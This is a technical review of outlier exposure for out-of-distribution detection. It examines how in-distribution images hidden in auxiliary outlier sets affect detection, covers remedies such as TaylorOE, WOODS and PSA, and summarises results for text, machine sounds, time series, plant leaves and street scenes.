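Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, measured how detection changes with c, the share of auxiliary images in each batch that are hidden CIFAR training images. They used half of the CIFAR training set, 25,000 images, as labelled data and hid the other half among 300K Random Images. Each batch had 128 labelled and 128 auxiliary images. They started from a classifier already trained on the ID data, fine-tuned it for 50 epochs and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table gives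 the mean FPR95 over six test sets, with ID data as the positive class and the energy score as the outlier score.

| Contamination rate | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-100, OE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.31% | 50.14% |
| 0.1 | 4.57% | 50.54% |
| 0.25 | 5.21% | 52.54% |
| 0.5 | 6.63% | 57.78% |
| 0.9 | 16.76% | 78.01% |
| 0.95 | 28.06% | 82.28% |
| No outlier training | 33.35% | 74.67% |

As in the calculation, 10% contamination barely reduced OE's benefit. When half of the auxiliary set was ID data, OE kept 92% of its benefit on CIFAR-10 and about 69% on CIFAR-100. At 90% contamination and above, the CIFAR-100 detector was worse than one trained without outliers.

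The contaminating images were a random half of the training data, so they came from all the classes in roughly equal numbers. The table therefore doesn't show that 10% contamination is safe when most of the contaminating images are of dogs. The hidden images also had the same style as the labelled ones, whereas images of dogs from another source may look different enough for the network to treat them separately.

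The number of true outliers falls as c rises, which complicates the comparison. The network processes about 1.25 million auxiliary images over 50 passes through the labelled data. All of them are true outliers when there is no contamination, but only about 62,500 are at c = 0.95. True outliers then make up only a twentieth of the average, so the penalty on them also carries less weight. This smaller weight probably explains little of the damage, since a far larger cut in λ did only modest harm in *The Best of Both Worlds*. Running OE with the same few outliers and no hidden ID images would show how much of the damage comes from having fewer true outliers.

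Fukuda and Aizawa attribute the damage to the size of the gradients, which determines how strongly each image changes the network. The classifier is usually much more confident about hidden ID images than about true outliers. If it gives a hidden cat a probability of 0.999 for "cat", the slope of the OE loss for that logit is about 0.90, compared with 0.45 for an outlier with a top probability of 0.55. Each hidden cat therefore initially changes the network about twice as strongly as that outlier.

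They then examined a network trained with OE at 90% contamination. The hidden CIFAR-10 images and the true outliers both had a low OE loss, so the network had learned to make low-confidence predictions on both. This fits their account, but it would also be expected if the gradients were equal, since nine out of ten auxiliary images were ID data.

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) had run a similar experiment with the same mixing design in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*. Averaged over five test sets, FPR95 for OE on CIFAR-100 was 45.0% with clean outliers, 53.1% at c = 0.5 and 75.4% at c = 0.95. Without outliers, it was 79.9% with the MSP score and 72.1% with the energy score. Heavily contaminated OE was therefore better than the MSP baseline but worse than the energy baseline, though the overall pattern was the same in both studies.

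They also tested mixtures whose outliers came from the same dataset as the test outliers. OE's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 at c = 0.9 was then 18.9%, compared with 73.6% when the outliers came from 300K Random Images. Training also lasted twice as long in this case, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. A team could collect this kind of data by saving the inputs its deployed classifier receives. Most would be ID images, but the outliers would be the kind the classifier needs to detect.

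### The cost in classification accuracy

Classifiers lose some accuracy when the auxiliary set is contaminated. In Katz-Samuels and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, accuracy was 76.0% before OE, 75.0% after OE with clean outliers and 73.0% when half of the outliers were ID images. More contamination did not lower it further, and it was 73.6% at c = 0.95.

Yang and colleagues found a larger drop with Tiny ImageNet, which does contain ID images. OE lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 91.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 70.5% on CIFAR-100, and they blame these images. But when Zhu and colleagues used the same outliers, accuracy fell by about half a point or less. They briefly fine-tuned an already trained classifier, while Yang and colleagues trained with outliers for 100 epochs at a high learning rate. Contamination seems to do less damage to a network that has already learned its classes, so a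 developer whose auxiliary set may be contaminated has a good reason to fine-tune.

A drop in accuracy on blurred or noisy images is not proof of contamination, because Li and colleagues saw one even with clean outliers.

### A loss that ignores the surest images

Fukuda and Aizawa's own method, TaylorOE, changes the penalty so that images the classifier is very sure about have almost no effect. The OE loss is the average of −log p over the classes, which can be written as an infinite sum:

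−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

TaylorOE keeps only the first t terms. When p is close to 1, the missing terms are negligible. When p is close to 0, −log p grows without limit but the shortened sum does not, so there is little to gain from raising a tiny probability. (The paper prints n! where the series has n. With factorials, the sum would barely change after ten terms, yet the method's results depend on whether t is 20 or 300, so the code presumably uses n.)

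For example, with ten classes and t = 20, a cat image hidden in the auxiliary set might have a probability of 0.9991 for "cat" and 0.0001 for every other class. The slope for the "cat" logit is 0.90 under OE but only 0.002 under TaylorOE. An outlier with a top probability of 0.55 and 0.05 for every other class keeps more than half of its influence, as its slope falls from 0.45 under OE to 0.27 under TaylorOE.

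| Contamination rate | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, TaylorOE | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, TaylorOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.31% | 4.28% | 50.14% | 41.48% |
| 0.5 | 6.63% | 5.22% | 57.78% | 42.83% |
| 0.9 | 16.76% | 8.67% | 78.01% | 50.85% |
| 0.95 | 28.06% | 11.38% | 82.28% | 61.29% |

The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that the method works as intended, because the two losses perform equally well with clean outliers and TaylorOE moves ahead as contamination grows. On CIFAR-100, TaylorOE leads by almost nine points even without contamination, so part of its advantage there has another cause.

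TaylorOE cannot distinguish a hidden cat from a true outlier that the classifier mistakes for a cat, and it ignores both. Fukuda and Aizawa suggest that this is why it did not combine well with a method that makes outliers more difficult. The best value of t also varies. On one CIFAR-10 test, it was 20 at c = 0.9 and 30 at c = 0.5. On CIFAR-100, it was 300, the highest they tried. A developer therefore needs some idea of the contamination rate to use the method well.

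Augustin and Hein soften the target instead. They first train with the uniform target on all auxiliary images, then train again with the average of the uniform target and the first classifier's prediction. A hidden cat with a prediction of 0.90 gets a target of 0.50 rather than 0.10. They also move the images that the classifier is most confident about into the labelled data. In theory, repeating this kind of training with the classifier's own predictions as targets removes the effect of contamination. With c = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, the ideal probability for a clear cat would rise from 0.71 to 0.91 after one repeat and 0.97 after two.

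### Training with a limit on false alarms

WOODS, Katz-Samuels and colleagues' method, doesn't try to find the hidden images. It trains the detector to accept as little of the mixed auxiliary set as possible, while limiting how many labelled ID images it may reject. The share of the mixture that the detector accepts is

c × (share of ID images accepted) + (1 − c) × (share of outliers accepted)

If the detector has to accept 95% of ID images, the first part can't fall below 0.95c, so the detector can lower the total only by rejecting outliers. A second limit keeps the classification loss below twice that of the original classifier. Training replaces these shares with smooth approximations and increases the penalty for exceeding a limit until the detector meets that limit.

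Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this comes close to the best detector that meets the limits. The possible shortfall on outliers is proportional to 1/(1 − c), so it is twice as large at c = 0.5 as with clean data, and 20 times as large at c = 0.95. Their CIFAR-100 results follow the same direction, though far less steeply:

| Contamination rate | FPR95, OE | FPR95, WOODS | Accuracy, OE | Accuracy, WOODS |
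|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 46.6% | 75.0% | 75.6% |
| 0.5 | 53.1% | 47.9% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| 0.8 | 64.7% | 50.8% | 72.9% | 75.3% |
| 0.9 | 73.6% | 54.3% | 73.5% | 75.6% |
| 0.95 | 75.4% | 59.1% | 73.6% | 75.9% |

WOODS kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original classifier's 76.0% at every contamination rate. With clean outliers, OE detected slightly more outliers than WOODS, so WOODS's limits did not improve detection there. Like the WOODS team, Fukuda and Aizawa got the best results with their own method. Their TaylorOE beat WOODS at high contamination, with an FPR95 of 11.4% against 17.8% on CIFAR-10 at c = 0.95.

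Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose their settings with a validation set that included clean outliers. Someone with only a contaminated collection would have to clean at least a small part of it by hand to do the same. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which applies WOODS to plant disease classification, builds its mixture from unlabelled plant images and ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from other classes. It describes WOODS's assumption of unlabelled mixed data as more realistic than those of the other methods it compares.

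### Sorting the auxiliary images during training

A third approach finds the hidden images and labels them, so that they help with classification. Yang and colleagues' method, unsupervised dual grouping (UDG), does this by using K-means before each epoch to sort the labelled and auxiliary images into 1,000 groups with similar features. If more than 80% of a group is labelled images of one class, the auxiliary images in the group get that label too. For example, a group with 50 labelled dogs and 10 auxiliary images is 83% labelled dogs, so the 10 images are labelled as dogs for that epoch. OE's uniform target applies only to the remaining auxiliary images.

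Yang and colleagues tested UDG on a benchmark they call semantically coherent, because it sorts test images by what they show rather than by which dataset they come from. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a picture of a dog from Tiny ImageNet counts as ID data. A detector scored better in older tests if it rejected that picture, which it could do by recognising the style of the dataset.

Relabelling made the tests only somewhat harder. For a detector based on the energy score, FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet rose from 1.6% in the old test to 50.6% in the new one, but relabelling accounted for only the last five percentage points. Most of the rise came from using a different part of the dataset and a smoother method of shrinking the images.

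Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that UDG has to make a decision about every image, including those it can't judge. Their method, PSA, adds a third option:

1. Train on the labelled data alone for 30 epochs, then record how familiar the network finds each labelled image, as measured by the energy score.
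2. Before each later epoch, treat an auxiliary image as ID data if it scores above 90% of the labelled images, and give it the class the network predicts.
3. Treat it as an outlier if it scores below the 30th percentile of the labelled images (the 10th for CIFAR-100).
4. Leave out everything in between for that epoch.
5. After 200 epochs, train again on the final selection.

PSA also adds a loss that pulls images of the same class together in feature space, with all the outliers counting as one class. The table compares the methods on the semantically coherent benchmark, with Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary set and MSP as the score. ET-OOD, published in 2023, also groups images. Accuracy is measured on all the ID test images, including those from other datasets.

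| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 58.27% | 94.42% | 81.45% | 75.53% |
| Plain OE | 50.53% | 91.29% | 80.06% | 69.51% |
| UDG | 36.22% | 92.28% | 75.45% | 67.38% |
| ET-OOD | 22.79% | 93.65% | 76.90% | 70.84% |
| PSA | 13.06% | 94.45% | 60.37% | 72.98% |

On CIFAR-10, PSA cut FPR95 by almost three quarters compared with plain OE and restored the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-100, PSA improved detection, but its accuracy remained below that of ordinary training. UDG was less accurate than plain OE on CIFAR-100.

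Not all of this improvement comes from removing hidden images. PSA's network trained for 400 epochs in total, compared with 100 for Yang and colleagues' network. Peng and colleagues' classifier without outliers also had an FPR95 of 46.0% on CIFAR-10, 12 points lower than the one in the table. Two of their other tests measure the effect of the selection more directly. When PSA could not leave images out, its FPR95 was 20.5% instead of 13.1%. When they retrained UDG on its final selection, its FPR95 rose from 36.2% to 44.4%, which suggests that the selection contained many mistakes.

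ET-OOD sorted all 100,000 auxiliary images into ID data and outliers, and its totals imply that about 11% of them belonged to CIFAR-10 classes. Only 14% of the images it labelled as ID data were ID, compared with 80% for PSA. But 7.1% of the images PSA used as outliers were still ID data, so it lowered the contamination rate only from about 11% to 7%. In Fukuda and Aizawa's experiment, completely removing 10% contamination improved FPR95 by 0.3 points. PSA's much larger gain probably comes more from the extra labels, the added loss and the longer training than from cleaner outliers, unless contamination in a few classes is far more harmful than contamination spread over all of them.

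The two teams disagree on whether grouping is necessary. Yang and colleagues found that grouping worked better than selecting individual images by their top probability. Grouping found birds with a confidence of only about 0.3, which a threshold would have missed. Peng and colleagues found that individual scores worked better than grouping as long as the method could leave out doubtful images. Their FPR95 was 14.9% even with the top probability instead of the energy score.

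PSA depends heavily on its thresholds. When Peng and colleagues accepted images above the 60th percentile, instead of the 90th, as ID data and images below the 10th as outliers, FPR95 rose to 85.3%, far worse than with no outliers. Leaving an image out is safer than guessing its label, especially since tens of thousands of outliers are usually enough.

### Auditing an auxiliary set

Rafiee, Gholamipoorfard and colleagues (2022) say in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* that only human supervision can guarantee that an auxiliary set has no ID images. Checking a million images by hand is impractical, but a developer can use the class names and a classifier to choose which ones to inspect.

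The easiest step is to compare the class lists, including synonyms, narrower terms and broader ones. Exact matching misses many overlaps. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes, because eight names are identical and "car" means the same as "automobile", but Rafiee and colleagues write that they share seven. Narrower terms such as "Chihuahua" are harder to spot, but WordNet can list them. ImageNet-22K also has broad classes, such as "hunting dog", that contain several narrower ones. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) uses 517,711 images from 500 ImageNet-22K classes that do not overlap with its 1,000 ID classes. Choosing whole classes like this is quick, but it doesn't remove images that show an ID object under another label, such as a dog in an image labelled "bucket".

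The developer should then search the auxiliary set for near-duplicates of the ID training and test images by comparing features from a pretrained network and looking at the closest pairs. The search should include test images because a copy of one in the auxiliary set trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on that image.

Next, the developer should inspect the auxiliary images that a classifier is most confident about. An ordinary classifier is a poor guide because it is also confident about many unrelated images. *HALO* (2025) describes a better approach, which earlier researchers used to find extra training data for CIFAR-10. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and a million random images from 80 Million Tiny Images, with the random images labelled as an eleventh class, "other". They then removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10's test images from the rest of the collection,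 applied the classifier to what remained, and kept the 50,000 images it was most confident about in each of the ten known classes. The classifier should be applied to images it was not trained on, because it could have memorised the random training images as "other".

This inspection should go class by class. Augustin and Hein set a separate confidence threshold for each class because the number of hidden images varies so much between classes. A person should make the final decision about which images to remove, since deleting every high-scoring image would also remove the near outliers that are most useful for detecting new classes.

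The developer can estimate how many hidden images remain in each class by sampling the images that the classifier assigns to that class separately from the rest. This is more efficient than sampling the whole set at random, because most images in a random sample will be unrelated to the class. Suppose that a set has 300,000 images and the classifier assigns 9,000 of them to "dog". A person checks 200 of these and finds 60 dogs, which implies about 2,700 in that group. The person also checks 1,000 of the other 291,000 images and finds one dog, which implies about 290 more. Dogs then make up roughly 1% of the set. The estimate is rough, because finding one dog in 1,000 images is compatible with anything from almost none to about 1,600 dogs in the larger group.

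Dividing this 1% by the class's share of the labelled data gives c in the formula for the ideal prediction. With ten equal classes, c is 0.1 and the ideal probability for a dog is 0.96, so the remaining dogs probably matter little. With a hundred equal classes, c is 1 and the probability is 0.67, so searching for more of them is worthwhile. The developer can also compare the average confidence on each class's validation images before and after OE. If confidence has fallen much further for one class than for the others, the auxiliary set probably still contains hidden images of that class.

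## Text, sound, time series, industrial images and street scenes

The findings from everyday photographs hold only partly for other kinds of data. A small set of outliers often gives most of the benefit, but only if it resembles the anomalies the detector has to find. Web pages worked well as outliers for a news summariser, and ten seconds of sound from a faulty machine noticeably improved a fault detector. Random photographs barely improved a detector of scratched screws, however many the researchers used.

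### Factory defects and textures

MVTec-AD contains photographs of manufactured items such as screws, bottles, wires and carpet. The training images show only intact items, and the detector has to find defective ones. Liznerski and colleagues used random photographs from ImageNet-22K as outliers and found that the number of outliers made little difference. With the full collection, hypersphere classification (HSC) had an AUROC of about 70% and the ordinary binary classifier 66%. A specialised method that uses a pretrained network reaches about 99%.

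A teapot differs from a screw in shape, colour and background, so a detector can separate the two by overall appearance, which is an easier cue than fine detail, as in the earlier example with colour and shape. A scratched screw has the same shape, colour and background as an intact one, so a detector that uses only overall appearance has an AUROC of 50% on scratched screws, however many photographs it is trained on. The real detectors did better than chance, probably because some defects, such as a broken bottle, also change the overall appearance.

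HSC outperforms the classifier here, the opposite of the result on ordinary photographs with a full outlier set. This is probably because HSC pulls normal samples toward a center, which makes it less dependent on the outliers.

The results for textures were more mixed. In this test, one of DTD's 47 texture classes, such as "cracked" or "braided", is normal and the others are anomalies.

| Detector | Outliers | AUROC on DTD |
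|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | None | 56.8% |
| HSC | ImageNet-22K | 72.7% |
| Binary classifier | ImageNet-22K | 73.3% |
| CLIP | None | 90.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | ImageNet-22K | 94.6% |

The number of photographs again had little effect, but the detectors that used them scored about 16 points higher than Deep SVDD. That gap probably overstates the benefit of the photographs, because Deep SVDD is a weak baseline. On CIFAR-10 it scored 64.8%, while the best method without outliers or pretraining scored 94.3%. Pretraining mattered more than the photographs, since CLIP did much better on textures without using any outliers.

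Outliers may still help detect factory defects if they look like defects. Liznerski and colleagues note that several leading methods for MVTec-AD train on artificial anomalies. But convincing anomalies are not easy to make. In Mirzaei and colleagues' comparison on factory defects, generated pictures of damaged items did slightly worse than photographs.

### Text

Hendrycks and colleagues got better detection on text by making the outliers more like the ID text. *AP-OOD* tests how many auxiliary texts a detector needs. The ID data are BBC news articles, and the detector is for PEGASUS, a model that summarises them. PEGASUS turns each word or part of a word into a vector. Detectors often average these vectors, which can hide a difference between texts. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same average as (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The AP-OOD method instead learns which vectors to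 give more weight.

The researchers left PEGASUS unchanged and trained the detector on 100,000 articles and up to 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. They also tested Deep SVDD and Deep SAD, a version of Deep SVDD that pushes outliers away from the ID data. The table gives FPR95 with ID data as the positive class.

| Test texts | AP-OOD, no outliers | AP-OOD, 10,000 outliers | Deep SVDD, no outliers | Deep SAD, 10,000 outliers |
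|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 12.88% | 0.05% | 74.20% | 1.18% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 5.78% | 0.39% | 36.05% | 1.49% |
| Reddit posts | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 0.00% |
| Casual dialogues | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.72% | 0.00% |
| Mean | 4.67% | 0.11% | 27.84% | 0.67% |

AP-OOD's mean AUROC rose with the number of outliers, from 98.91% with none to 99.94% with 10,000. On Reddit posts and dialogues, eight outliers were enough for near-perfect results with every method except one, which cannot run with fewer than 1,024. But detection of news from other publishers, which is harder to tell from BBC articles, continued to improve with more outliers.

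The gap in mean FPR95 between AP-OOD and the simpler detector shrank from 23 points to about half a point once there were 10,000 outliers. AP-OOD's "no outliers" scores depend partly on C4, because the researchers used some C4 texts to choose the detector's settings.

Random web text may work better here than random photographs do for screws because a web collection probably includes news articles, which would provide near outliers without anyone having to select them. The collection could also include some BBC articles, but detection was still good despite any such contamination.

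The results were less even for an English–French translation model, with 100,000 outliers from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web text:

| Test texts | FPR95, no outliers | FPR95, 100,000 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.1% | 11.6% |
| Subtitles | 66.4% | 29.3% |
| IT | 21.9% | 16.9% |
| News, 2014 test set | 95.1% | 63.2% |
| Medical | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| Law | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Mean of all eight test sets | 75.3% | 49.4% |

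The mean improved by 26 points, but the detector got worse on medical and legal texts. On legal texts it was slightly worse than random guessing, which would accept 95% of the outliers. AUROC for medical texts rose by about one point, so the decline there depends on the threshold. *AP-OOD* warns that auxiliary outliers unlike those met in use can misplace the decision boundary. Someone with a large set of web text should still test each kind of document separately.

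### Machine sounds

Recordings of faulty machines are scarce because breaking machines on purpose is expensive. *Serial-OE* (Kuroyanagi, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the normal sounds of other machines as outliers. To monitor fans, for example, a network is trained to separate fans from pumps, valves and other machines. All the recordings contain similar factory noise, so the network has to rely on the sound of the machine itself. A second model, fitted to one fan, then measures how unusual a recording is for that fan.

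The dataset covers 41 machines of six types, with about 1,000 normal ten-second clips for each machine. When the network monitors one type, the other five supply roughly 34,000 clips as outliers. The main measure, aAUC, averages the usual AUROC with a version that covers only low false alarm rates. The full method's aAUC was 93.5%, compared with 91.5% without the loss that separates the monitored type from the others.

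The researchers then added between one and 32 clips of real faults for each machine. A single ten-second clip improved aAUC by 2.4%, slightly more than the loss function that uses thousands of clips from other machines did.

As in the experiments with a single outlier image, the network was trained on the same few examples many times. Each batch of 128 clips included one clip of a real fault, and training took roughly 11,000 batches per machine type. With one faulty clip for each of about seven machines, each faulty clip would appear more than a thousand times, in random two-second pieces that were often mixed with other sounds.

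Real faults helped even more without the labels that identify individual machines. With neither these labels nor real faults, aAUC was 74.1%. Adding 32 faulty clips, a little over five minutes of sound, raised it to at least the 89.4% scored by a competing method that used the labels.

These gains apply to faults like those in the training clips. Each machine type has only three or four kinds of fault, and the clips are not labeled by kind of fault, so the experiment could not test whether training on one kind helps detect another. As with Fort and colleagues' ten images, the experiment supports adding each failure to the training data so the detector can catch similar ones later.

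Kuroyanagi and colleagues also tested the opposite kind of contamination by hiding faulty clips among the normal ones. Every method got worse as they hid more clips. They estimate that finding and correctly labelling about 80 seconds of this faulty sound could improve aAUC by nearly 5%. A factory therefore has two reasons to check its machine recordings for breakdowns.

### Time series

*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares near and far outliers on 158 datasets from two archives, UCR for single-channel recordings and UEA for multichannel ones. Each dataset serves as ID data in turn. Near outliers come from datasets of the same kind of signal, such as heart recordings, and far outliers come from datasets of other kinds.

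The researchers trained on far outliers when they tested on near ones, and on near outliers when they tested on far ones. Their detector, HyperTF, groups each class around its own direction in feature space and pushes the outliers away from ID data. It scores an input by its distance from the classes. The last column adds MixOE, which blends outliers with ID data. FPR95 treats ID data as positive.

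| Archive | Training outliers | Test outliers | FPR95, no outliers | FPR95, with outliers | FPR95, with MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR | Far | Near | 12.91% | 12.56% | 12.54% |
| UEA | Far | Near | 6.05% | 4.94% | 4.88% |
| UCR | Near | Far | 2.12% | 1.90% | 1.92% |
| UEA | Near | Far | 3.30% | 4.21% | 3.03% |

Far outliers helped slightly with near tests on both archives, whereas distant photographs slightly hurt detection of new bird species. But the tests are not equally difficult, because a heart recording from another dataset can differ in its sensor and preparation as well as its content, while a new bird is photographed in the same style as the known ones.

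Near outliers did not reliably improve results on far tests. On UEA, FPR95 fell slightly for each of the five largest groups of signals but rose from 1.3% to 5.6% for the remaining kinds, which made the average worse. The near set is smaller and less varied than the far set, so its closeness may not be the cause of the worse average. MixOE lowered FPR95 to 3.03%, which would make sense if the near set lacked variety.

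Some near outliers may not be outliers. The UCR datasets FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain have the same recording length, the same number of classes and 2,850 test recordings each, and seem to differ mainly in the size of the training set. When one is the ID data, the benchmark counts the other as a near outlier. This would contaminate the auxiliary set if the other dataset were used for training, and would penalise a detector for accepting familiar recordings if it were used for testing.

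On the near tests, plain OE did worse than an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. Its FPR95 was 72.6% versus 67.0% for UCR, and 76.1% versus 62.5% for UEA. All four figures use the MSP score, which works badly on this benchmark. Even HyperTF trained with outliers had an FPR95 of 84.6% on the UEA near tests when scored with MSP.

The outliers also made classification worse. HyperTF's F1 score, which combines precision and recall over the known classes, fell from 82.5% to 79.1% on UCR and from 81.7% to 80.7% on UEA. The drop on UCR is large given that FPR95 improved by less than half a point there.

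### Plant diseases

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* compares OE with an explicit outlier class, an extra class that the classifier learns to predict for outliers. The ID data are 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, either healthy or with one of four diseases. Both methods use the same 1,600 outliers from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. The table gives AUROC on three test sets and the average accuracy over the five leaf classes.

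| Method | Outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | None | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | None | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| OE | 1,600 | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy training | 1,600 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Explicit outlier class | 1,600 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

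The explicit outlier class was almost perfect and did not reduce accuracy. The paper treats it as an upper limit because it needs labelled outliers from the start. But OE also used these images, labelled as outliers, so a difference in data does not explain the result.

The two methods also differ in other ways that could affect the comparison. The outlier-class network started from ImageNet weights, while OE fine-tuned a finished disease classifier at a much lower learning rate. The outlier-class network also had separate yes-or-no outputs, which improved detection considerably even without outliers. A fairer test would train both from the same weights with the same kind of output. The ordinary classifier's score on flowers is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives it as 58%, roughly what reversing the outlier score would produce.

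The 1,600 outliers were enough for the network to recognise photographs that do not show apple leaves. The paper calls the flowers near outliers, but they come from a different collection, and a network could probably reject them without having learned anything about leaf disease. A grower is more likely to photograph a leaf with an unknown disease or a leaf from another crop, and the study tests neither. The results for birds and screws suggest that photographs of random objects would help much less with such leaves.

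Training with OE from the start was unstable on only about 10,000 images, so the study used fine-tuning instead. A high learning rate combined with a heavy penalty on outliers could also make the network's predictions nearly uniform even for the leaves.

### Street scenes

An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises. Training treats every unlabelled object as background, so the detector can learn to ignore unexpected objects on the road. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) adds outliers to the training scenes and teaches the detector to label them as one extra class.

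SynOE-OD starts with 90 kinds of object that ChatGPT listed as unusual in a street. Stable Diffusion paints them into photographs, in place of a known object or on an empty part of the road. Grounding DINO then checks each painted object and corrects its bounding box. The resulting set has 10,702 photographs with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 outliers.

The table shows the average precision (AP) of a DINO-DETR detector with a ResNet-50 backbone on three sets of real outliers and on known objects. AP is higher when a detector finds more objects, draws tighter boxes and raises fewer false alarms. The researchers kept the number of photographs fixed and varied the share of painted ones they used.

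| Test | No painted images | 25% of them | 50% | 70% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known objects | 40.4% | 40.0% | 39.9% | 39.2% | 38.7% |
| RoadObstacle | 12.0% | 46.4% | 48.2% | 48.1% | 48.7% |
| RoadAnomaly | 2.4% | 26.1% | 26.2% | 25.5% | 26.0% |
| LostAndFound | 5.2% | 29.9% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 32.2% |

A quarter of the painted images, with between 3,000 and 4,000 outliers, gave more than 90% of the full set's gain on every test. It lowered AP on known objects by 0.4 points, compared with 1.7 for the full set. Part of this drop occurs because painting over a known object removes an example of its class. In a separate comparison, rare classes that lost examples this way had the largest drops, including 3.5 points for bicycles.

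Twenty of the 90 kinds of object also occur in the test sets. The researchers removed these from training and, as a control, separately removed 20 kinds that do not occur in the test sets, such as printers and lamps.

| Detector | Test | All 90 kinds | Without 20 kinds found in the tests | Without 20 other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-DETR | RoadObstacle | 48.7% | 47.2% | 48.3% |
| DINO-DETR | RoadAnomaly | 26.0% | 25.8% | 25.9% |
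| DINO-DETR | LostAndFound | 32.0% | 30.5% | 31.5% |
| Grounding DINO | RoadAnomaly | 29.3% | 28.4% | 27.7% |
| Grounding DINO | LostAndFound | 29.2% | 25.6% | 25.1% |

Removing the shared kinds hurt DINO-DETR slightly more than removing the others, but the reverse was true for Grounding DINO. The benefit of painted outliers therefore does not depend much on the same kinds appearing in the tests. However, both detectors had already been trained on large collections of labelled objects, which may have included some of the removed kinds.

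Ilyas and colleagues attribute the losses to a less varied set of outliers. Each removal also cut the number of outliers by about 18%, so reduced variety may not be the only cause. Small differences are also unreliable here, because the paper reports an AP of 32.0% for DINO-DETR on LostAndFound in one comparison and 29.8% in another, after what it describes as the same training.

Contamination had a clearer effect. Stable Diffusion sometimes replaced a car with another car instead of an outlier, and the new car would then be labeled as an outlier in the training data. Grounding DINO found 1,307 of these cases, about 7% of the attempts to paint an outlier. Restoring the original cars raised AP on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. This fits the earlier calculation that a low contamination rate can do real harm when the hidden images all belong to one class.

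The form of the outliers mattered too. VOS makes outliers in feature space and uses them to judge boxes the detector has already drawn. It found only 16 of the 557 obstacles in RoadObstacle because it cannot flag an object that has no box. SynOE-OD found 474, but it also raised 471 false alarms, compared with 17 for VOS.

### Which findings recur

The most consistent finding is that the first outliers added help most. A quarter of the painted images was nearly enough for street scenes, eight texts were enough for the easier text tests, and one clip of a fault produced a measurable gain in machine sound. But a flat curve can mean that the outliers contain little useful information, as on MVTec-AD. A developer should compare the result with that of a strong detector that uses no outliers before deciding the auxiliary set is large enough.

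The advice to use varied photographs of ordinary objects does not hold in every domain. Such photographs helped a leaf classifier reject cars and flowers, but they failed for factory defects. For machine sounds, the best outliers were real faults from the same machines. Evidence about the effect of variety alone is weaker outside photographs because the time-series and street-scene studies also changed the number of outliers.

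The uniform target of plain OE does not work reliably in these domains either. It did worse than training without outliers on the near time-series tests, and worse than an explicit outlier class on plants. The successful systems for text, sound and street scenes did not use it. Their results are good evidence that auxiliary outliers can help in these domains, but they don't show that plain OE would benefit as much from the same data.
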